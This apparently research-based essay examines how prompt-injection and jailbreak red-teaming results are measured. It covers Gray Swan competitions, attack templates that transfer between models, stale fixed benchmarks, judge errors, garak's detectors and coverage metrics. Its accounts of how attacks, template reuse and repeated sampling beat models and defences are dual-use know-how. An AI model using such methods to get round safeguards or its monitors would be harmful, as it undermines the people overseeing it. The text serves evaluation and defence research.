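Fifty of the 464 participants in the later competition accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, so their habits and favourite ideas shape the data far more than the participant count suggests. The published 95% confidence interval for the success rate in tool-use scenarios runs from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow depends on treating every attempt as independent. The true uncertainty must be wider, because one person's successive attempts usually have a lot in common.

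Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only if the text, model and scenario were all identical. If a participant changed one comma, the new version counted as another attack. The same text sent to all 13 models counted 13 times. This rule is sensible for measuring how often attacks succeed, but the resulting total doesn't measure how many different ideas participants tried.

To see how varied the attacks were, the researchers had a language model label the strategies in them, then grouped the labels into 27 broad strategies. Attempts used about four each on average. About 138,500 attempts, just over half, argued that the harmful action was justified, while only about 1,550, or 0.6%, used another language or switched between languages. Those 1,550 succeeded 1.9% of the time, a lower rate than for most strategies, but they are too few, and possibly the work of too few people, to be good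 evidence that agents are safe in other languages.

One template, by contrast, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The researchers found it by searching the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks based on this template, all from one person. The group with the next widest reach worked in 8 scenarios and also came from a single participant. Counting each success separately would credit the first person with 63 discoveries, but a developer would probably want to treat them as one weakness that appears in many places.

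Repetition is even clearer in the spring challenge, where more than 98% of the 62,137 successful attacks broke a pairing of model and scenario that someone had already broken. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were only 968 pairings. Participants broke all of them, which is 100% coverage of the challenge's own grid, with an average of about 64 successes per pairing. The top five participants tied at exactly 924 "unique breaks", or 21 × 44. Gray Swan apparently counted each pairing once per person, and these five had probably broken every scenario on 21 of the 22 models.

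Some of those repeats surely used new methods, but the prize rules gave people little reason to look for another method once they had broken a pairing. Organisers who wanted more variety could pay extra for successful attacks that reviewers judged to be of a new kind, although reviewing thousands of entries would take time and cause disputes.

### Why successes kept rising in a straight line

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), the organisers' own account, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts for each model. The lines were roughly straight. The team saw "no sign of a plateau" and concluded that more effort always produced more successes.

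Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at a steady rate of 8.5%, or about once in 12 attempts, and against Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.5%, or about once in 200. A defender can't count on attackers running out of successful attacks after the first few thousand tries.

But a straight line can't show whether people were still finding new kinds of failure. If models A and B each receive 10,000 attempts, and attackers succeed 300 times against each at an even pace, the two graphs will look the same. Yet on model A, someone may have found a trick in the first hour that everybody then reused with small changes, while every success on model B exploited a different weakness. In that case, model A may need only one repair, but model B needs 300 and almost certainly has more weaknesses that nobody has found.

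To tell model A from model B, the researchers would have to plot the number of distinct kinds of failure against the number of attempts. The curve would stop at one for model A and keep climbing for model B. Its shape would also depend on how finely they divided the kinds. It would flatten early for either model if they used 27 broad strategies, each of which appeared in more than 1,000 attempts, but it would never flatten if they counted every rewording as a separate kind. They would also have to decide how finely to divide the kinds before statistically estimating how many remained unseen.

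Some of the lines seem to have kept climbing, at times steeply, because people reused attacks that worked. Several models' lines steepened between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because people found an effective strategy and then applied it again. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time people discovered templates that worked widely.

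A steady rate can also result from changes that cancel out. Participants get better with practice, which raises the rate, but they also use up the easy targets, which lowers it. The competition released its scenarios in waves, so participants got new targets partway through. If everyone had kept attacking the original scenarios, the rate might well have changed.

### Attacks that carry over between models

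After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each on every compatible model, including two that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Most models' rates were far higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

Attacks that broke strong models often worked on other models, but attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The spring challenge had produced a similar pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

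The 44 attacks are a small sample. A rate of 44% means about 19 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 58%. The range would be wider if several of the attacks came from one person or template. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make attacks look more transferable than they would otherwise.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Most of the pattern can be explained more simply by differences in attack strength and model resistance, since an attack strong enough to break the most resistant model will usually break the others. These differences can't explain everything, though. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more vulnerable when operating a computer screen than when using other tools, while most of the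 other models were most vulnerable during tool use. At least 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on none of the closed models.

Testers with a small budget could therefore search for attacks on their most resistant model and replay the successes on the others. This would find many failures with little effort but miss weaknesses that only the less resistant models have, such as those 95. Testing the same attacks on 13 models is much less informative than running 13 independent campaigns, because the models tend to fail on the same attacks.

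Attacks did not always succeed when rerun on the same model they had originally broken. The competition ran each attack only once per model, so a recorded success may have come from an attack that usually fails, and a recorded failure from one that could have worked on another run. Dziemian and colleagues say that repeated runs would give more stable results.

### Turning successes into fixed test sets

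Each competition produced a set of attacks that developers can rerun. To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the organisers of the spring challenge rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. They tested 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the challenge. Models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them when tested with ten.

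The later competition's set is the same 2,679 attacks that the researchers used to study transfer, with up to nine for each pairing. Such sets are convenient because every new model faces the same attacks and rerunning them costs little. The organisers of the spring challenge estimated that computing for their transfer experiments cost around $1,000, less than 1% of the prize money.

The benchmark didn't stay difficult. In late 2025, attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic still reported ART results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, alongside adaptive tests and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. It then announced that Mythos 5 had the best result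 yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark.

By August 2026, Anthropic had replaced ART because its models resisted almost every attack, which left little room to measure improvement. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes, and that it has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The new set already leaves little room to measure improvement in the strongest models. When attackers had 15 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0%.

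### Why fixed sets go out of date

Each attack in a fixed set was included because it broke a model that existed at the time. Developers then improve their models, and some can use the attacks to do so. Dziemian says that companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so that they can train defences, while Gray Swan holds back the rest. Of the 2,679 attacks, Claude models were the source of 337 and the four open-weight models of 957, so Anthropic could train on attacks from sources that make up 48% of the set. The held-back attacks are not entirely new either, because the same templates appear in attacks on different models.

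The mix of attacks makes the set easier for strong models. It includes 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, because so few attacks on Claude worked. A new model as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 will resist most of the set from the start. Developers comparing strong models should report results separately for the attacks that succeeded against strong models, though the comparison will be imprecise with only a few dozen attacks.

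A set also goes out of date because its contents stay the same while attackers change their methods and agents gain new tools. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates on weak or fixed tests. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that three recent Claude models resisted almost all jailbreaks that used disguises prepared in advance but were more vulnerable to attacks that adapted to their replies.

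The newest results on a single fixed attack are lower still. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection planted the same message in the material that each agent read. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out the attacker's instruction in 949 trials on one set of tasks or 560 on another, and several other 2026 models had a 0.0% attack success rate on at least one set. If the trials were independent, zero in 949 would suggest a true rate below about 0.3% for that message on similar tasks. Reflection warns that zero observed successes doesn't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks or in other environments.

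A falling score on an old set of attacks may therefore mean that a model resists prompt injection better in general, that it has learned to recognise those particular attacks, or both. Testing it on new attacks written by equally skilled people can distinguish between these explanations, as hidden items do in a regression suite.

### Planned rounds and the US institute's conclusions

Dziemian describes a plan for Gray Swan to update the benchmark every quarter through further competitions, with new scenarios and the latest models. Successive rounds will be hard to compare, because a lower success rate could come from either the new scenarios or the new models. Reusing a few undisclosed scenarios from one round to the next would help, as long as companies don't receive the attacks on them.

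The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, helped analyse the later competition and receives its data. Its main conclusion for evaluators, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, is that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to the target. CAISI considers competitions especially useful for models that already resist known, fixed attacks. It also finds that models differed sharply in robustness and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a science test score and the attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

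CAISI lists efficient coverage of the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks" among the remaining problems. Gray Swan could help by publishing, for each round, how many distinct templates succeeded and how many of those only one participant found. Statisticians use counts like these to estimate how much a search has missed, and publishing them would not reveal how any attack works.

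## Why attack success rates mislead

Gray Swan's later competition produced a success rate of 3.2% or 12.8%, depending on which attempts counted. Its organisers published both rates, so readers can choose the one they need. Many studies publish only one, which readers then compare with rates counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft, examines when such comparisons make sense.

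They use a drug trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. The difference is no evidence that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues divide a threat model for jailbreaks into three parts. The success criterion, *s*, is the correct verdict on whether a response is a failure, such as the verdict an expert would reach by applying the company's policy. The goal distribution, *D*, is the mix of harmful requests that matter to the tester. The conditions, *C*, include what the attackers know, what they can change and how often they may try.

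The tester wants to know α, the probability that an attacker working under conditions *C* achieves a goal drawn from *D*, with success defined by *s*. Testers can't observe α directly, so they run the attack on a finite list of requests, have a judge mark the results, and use the share marked as successes as their estimate. Running more tests reduces the random error in that estimate, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list of requests or a judge that doesn't apply *s* correctly.

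An attack success rate can depend heavily on whether the attacks were developed for the model being tested. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development.

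A comparison of two success rates is therefore valid only if the two values of α are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a sound measurement of its own α, which they call measurement validity.

### One response against 392

The paper's main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran a 500-step search for text to add to the request, but then drew only one response.

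If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, *K* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries would almost certainly be counted as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG. The published rates therefore can't establish which method is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the different texts it produced during its search.

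Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent the study's 100 requests to Llama 2 models 49 times under each setting. On the 13B chat model, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased.

The success rate over repeated tries rose because higher randomness spread the successes over more requests. If two requests in ten always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% however many times the tester tries. If each of the ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rate for one try is still 20%, but over 49 tries all ten will almost certainly succeed at least once.

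The same effect can make a simple baseline look like a sophisticated attack. A large study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, against unmodified requests with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at high randomness, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the result is useful only as evidence about measurement. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should first show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

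Applying the formula to an average can instead overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. If half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the rest never do, the average is 1%, but even after 392 tries each, the share that succeed at least once can't exceed 50%. When CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A uniform 57% chance per try would have raised it to almost 100%, so the attacks evidently worked much better on some tasks than on others.

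SABER, a Microsoft tool, allows for this variation by assuming that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a small number of tries. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* tries then falls roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* comes from the fitted curve. The share would fall much faster if every request had the same *p*. However, the forecast for 1,000 tries is reliable only if the assumed curve is accurate, and a few tries per request provide little information about probabilities close to zero.

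The right success rate to report depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep retrying against one target needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the share of goals achieved at least once. For someone who sends one malicious email to each of a million people, the relevant measure is the success rate per try, and a 1% rate means about 10,000 victims. The documentation for garak, an open-source scanner for language models, describes both a pooled rate over all responses and a "hit@k" rate for repeated tries.

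### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate companies' usage policies, with ten in each of 16 categories. When sent once and unmodified, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories. Rates that high could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless. For example, one request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work.

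Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that had probably applied. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Many of the requests named no candidate or cause and asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, so a model that replied "yes, tell me more" had not yet written anything.

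The published examples of Llama 3's answers show how much this can distort a success rate. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly a violation and responded to the other nine, sometimes only by asking for details. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report 90%, even though no response clearly broke the policy. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and presented them as failures to enforce OpenAI's ban.

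Readers could disagree about the borderline requests because the policy also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning. A strict reader might keep eight of the ten requests and a lenient reader just one. Either choice is defensible, but the tester has to make it before running the attacks, or the success rate has no clear meaning. The 83% from repeated sampling was measured on the same 160 requests, so some of those successes were probably harmless answers too.

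Comparing attack success rates between categories can also mislead because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. If both sets were samples of what users really ask, the comparison would show which kind of failure is more common in use.

### Equal accuracy, different rates

The judge's errors can give two equally safe systems different attack success rates, even when the requests are valid and both systems get the same number of tries. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake.

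Take a test with one response per request. A share α of the responses are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. The reported rate will therefore be, on average,

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's false positive and false negative rates differ between the systems.

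| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, which misses more real successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. This can happen in practice if one system has an unusual way of refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

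False alarms distort the reported attack success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks but also wrongly flags 5% of the failed ones. The reported rate is about 5.9%, most of it false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.4%, which makes a real improvement look trivial.

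Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on two older Llama models and scored the same responses with eight judges taken from published studies. For the weaker attack, one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 4.2% as successes on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

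All eight judges agreed on 928 of those responses, most of them plainly harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had found. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy but do badly on the responses that determine the success rate.

Two of the judges ranked the two models in opposite order. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It scored responses without the requests, and it flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the moderation tool's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was largely due to these wrongly flagged refusals.

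Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently, and then neither is simply wrong. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding underwear. The story roughly met the request, but hardly anyone would have believed it. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance with a request from harmful consequences, and they weighed the two differently by subject when labeling responses. They counted a response about weapons as harmful if it gave steps, even steps that would fail, but counted fake news only if it was plausible. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

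The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as a success. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

Large differences remain visible despite many of these problems. All eight judges scored the stronger attack far above the weaker one, with gaps ranging from 58 to 91 points. The choice of judge is most likely to mislead when successful attacks are rare or the systems perform similarly, as is often the case when a developer compares a new version with the last one.

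### What a scanner's rules miss

Many developers get their first success rates from an automated scanner, which supplies both the attacks and the judges. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for the software company Red Hat, recommends NVIDIA's garak to teams that want to test a chatbot on their own hardware. garak has more than 190 probes for problems ranging from data leakage to prompt injection. Its judges, called detectors, are mostly programmed rules that search a response for particular words or patterns.

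Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested those rules in garak 0.13.2 for their 2026 paper *When Scanners Lie*. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 responses. They then gave the same responses to a second judge, the language model Grok 4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

The two judges, a set of rules and Grok, disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. To help settle which was right, a third judge, GPT-5.2, labelled the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The rules matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok did 89% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%.

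These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgments being correct. GPT-5.2 and Grok are both language models and may make the same mistakes. In the hand-labelled sample, GPT-5.2 wrongly counted ten responses as successes. Seven of these were in two categories about encoded text and terminal control codes, where it sometimes accepted a partial result. An exact rule may be more accurate in those categories, so the comparison could make the rules look worse than they are.

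Erez and colleagues also write that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the judge. The appendix defines this figure as the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, which the researchers add to and subtract from Grok's success rate. It is neither a confidence interval nor a comparison with garak's own rules. If Grok flags 40 of 100 responses and GPT-5.2 disagrees on 33, the interval runs from 7% to 73%. But if GPT-5.2 rejects 17 of Grok's flags and flags 16 responses that Grok did not, its own rate is 39%. The rate changes by the full 33 points only if every disagreement goes the same way. The reported 59.5% agreement for one category, *Topic*, would imply about 40 points instead of 33.

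The results for single categories are more useful for choosing a judge. The rules matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of responses in *Misleading*, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, and on 21% in *MalwareGen*, which asks for malicious code. Rules fail at such tasks because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. A rule that searches for stock refusals will count "that claim isn't true" as a successful attack if the phrase isn't on its list. A rule that searches for a forbidden word will flag a refusal that repeats the word.

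Rules can also miss successful attacks. Some of garak's detectors look for a marker that a jailbroken model is expected to print. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, these detectors do not cover responses that comply without printing the marker.

The rules did better than Grok in four categories. In one, *AV Spam Scanning*, success means printing a known test signature, and the rules were right every time. A deterministic check works better when success is an exact event that a program can detect, such as a payment, a deleted file or a secret string in the output. If success depends on what a passage means or whether a reader would believe it, the judge has to be a person or a capable model. Gray Swan's competition used both methods, with programmed checks for the agents' actions and a model to judge concealment.

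A scanner can use both rules and a language model. Erez and colleagues replaced garak's rules with Grok one category at a time, starting with those where Grok helped most. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and then fell slightly, because the remaining rules were as good as Grok or better. Using Grok for every category added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

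### Retries multiply false alarms

Repeated tries compound judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the formula for repeated tries gives a 98% chance that it will flag at least one of 392 harmless responses. A system that never fails would therefore have a reported attack success rate of about 98%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence of this. The study tested five attacks on four open models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to select responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those responses. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would mean only 22% were harmful, although it prints the two percentages the other way round. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest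 afterwards.

The title refers to four other judges, which were right little more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. But the sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had already rated as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the result does not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary output. The labellers also counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong, so a judge that required usable instructions would reasonably label some responses differently.

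A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. For a serious failure, a person can then read the flagged responses and confirm that at least one is a real failure, which takes far less work than reading all 10,000 responses.

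### Correcting a rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can work backwards from the reported rate to α. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges the equation for the expected rate to give a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B, which removes the false difference between them.

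In practice, the tester has to estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample of responses labeled by people, and those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the judged responses and the human-labeled sample. Suppose the judge flags 600 of system B's 1,000 responses, and people label a separate sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 60%. Having the judge score more responses narrows the interval only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the tester would need roughly 640 human labels to get within five points either way.

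Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide for a judge with the same error rates. But the judge in that case flags 30% of responses, which is exactly its false positive rate, so the estimated true rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

They also show that dividing the labels unevenly helps. When real successes are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so people should label more harmless responses than harmful ones. A small first batch, perhaps ten of each, is enough to plan the rest.

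The correction fails if the judge is poor or the labels are too few. If a judge flags harmless responses nearly as often as harmful ones, TPR − FPR is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating one of the error rates on a film dataset. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, which is impossible for a true rate.

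A random sample from a robust system has the same weakness, because 200 responses with a 1% failure rate contain only about two real failures. The tester can instead sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses. People label 200 of the flagged responses and find 60 harmful, or 30%, which suggests about 150 real successes among the 500. They also label 300 of the 9,500 unflagged responses and find three harmful, which suggests about 95 more. The estimated total is 245 successes, or 2.5%, about half the judge's 5%.

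*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, which is only the first part of this calculation. In the example, that would give 1.5% and leave out the harmful responses the judge missed. The number missed is hard to estimate, however, because three harmful responses in a sample of 300 are consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 275 among the 9,500.

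Testers will want to reuse one set of labels for several systems, since labelling is the expensive step. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is possible in principle if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, but that assumption failed for systems A and B. A tester who compares two models should therefore have people label responses from both without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence their own. The labels must also match the unit of the rate. A correction for single responses can't simply be applied to the share of goals achieved at least once in 392 tries.

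### What has to match before two rates are compared

Testing two systems with an identical procedure isn't enough to make their attack success rates comparable, and it isn't always necessary. Once a developer has trained on a test's requests, the test no longer measures the same thing, as with a regression suite. A company that wants to compare toxic replies in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different requests, and possibly different judges, for each language. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating the threat model first, checking that complying with each request would really be a violation, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

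Published logs would help more than another summary figure. If a tester publishes every attempt with the full response and the judge's verdict, others can calculate the success rate for one attempt or fifty, apply a different judge, and leave out doubtful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough.

Failure rates from scanners such as garak also need careful reading. garak can attach confidence intervals to its rates, and it adjusts the intervals for a detector's errors if those errors have been measured. Otherwise it treats the detector as perfect, so the interval may be too narrow and centered on the wrong rate. garak also compares a model's score with those of a group of reference models, which shows whether a 10% failure rate is unusual for a given probe, but the comparison changes when garak's developers update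 the group.

None of this applies to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism because it produces examples of unwanted behaviour, including unexpected kinds, without trying to measure how common that behaviour is. If a tester gets an agent to pay an unapproved refund, and the payment record confirms it, the developer has a fault to fix however many tries it took.

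## Measuring how many attack techniques work

Even an accurate attack success rate doesn't show whether the successes came from many weaknesses or from one. *AutoPI*, a November 2026 paper on prompt injection, proposes also reporting technique coverage, the share of listed techniques that worked at least once. The paper also presents an attack tool of the same name that works through such a list.

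The list, called PIAtlas, divides prompt injections into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques according to how the attacker writes the planted text. It ignores where the text appears and what the attacker wants, so a technique that works both in an email and on a web page counts once. Coverage depends on the level at which it is measured. An attacker who succeeds in all 6 classes (100%) might do so with only 17 techniques (50%) and 33 sub-techniques (25%). The two researchers who built AutoPI also compiled PIAtlas, so their tool searches the same list that they use to score it and its rivals.

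### Why leaving out techniques flatters a system

Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be the share of scenarios in which a system withstands the best attacker who may use only techniques from class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and *S* is the set that the testers tried, then

min<sub>c in S</sub> *R*<sub>c</sub> ≥ min<sub>c in C</sub> *R*<sub>c</sub>

Leaving out a class of attack can raise a system's worst reported result but can't lower it, because the full set includes every tested class. Suppose a system withstands six classes of attack in 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 40% of scenarios. Testers who try all six report a worst result of 40%. If they leave out the last class, they report 70%, and if they leave out any other, they still report 40%.

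The difference can be large. *AutoPI* cites results on Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. An ideal attacker would never do better with fewer options, so the general search must have missed attacks that the restricted one found, which shows that an attacker allowed to use every technique may not explore them all.

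A system's score against the class of attack it handles worst still overstates how well it would withstand an attacker who can switch classes. If one class breaks 30 scenarios in 100 and another breaks a different 30, the system withstands each class in 70% of scenarios. An attacker who uses both breaks 60, so the system withstands only 40%.

The inequality is about which classes the testers tried, whereas technique coverage counts the techniques that worked. The inequality is therefore a good reason to publish a list of what the testers tried, but it doesn't by itself justify the coverage score. *AutoPI* presents the worst-class result as an illustration and the coverage score as the practical measure.

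### More successes but fewer vulnerabilities

The paper's main evidence that success rates and coverage can diverge comes from another study, *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system from Google and Michigan State University. *ASPIRE* defines a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and a place where the agent reads the planted text. Repeated successes with the same combination count as one vulnerability.

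ASPIRE combines two kinds of search. One confirms and extends attacks that look promising, and the other looks for new weaknesses. He et al. also ran each search alone. The search that built on promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The search for new weaknesses succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together, the two searches succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96.

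The experiment's design made some of this difference likely, because the first search could use only the candidates that ASPIRE had identified before testing began. The combined run may also have had more tests, since each search can propose up to eight per round. But the results show that a success rate depends on which tests the attacker chooses. A search can raise its success rate by returning to easy targets, even though trying unfamiliar combinations, which fail more often, may reveal more.

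He and colleagues then tested three published defences. The table gives success rates as shares of tests, averaged over the domains in each of two simulated task sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
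| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most on both sets, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities. Their vulnerability counts differ by only six, and both come from searches that involve chance, so another run might reverse their order. The number of attack methods that worked stayed at six under every defence. With so few methods on the list, a defence could stop most attacks of every kind without changing that number.

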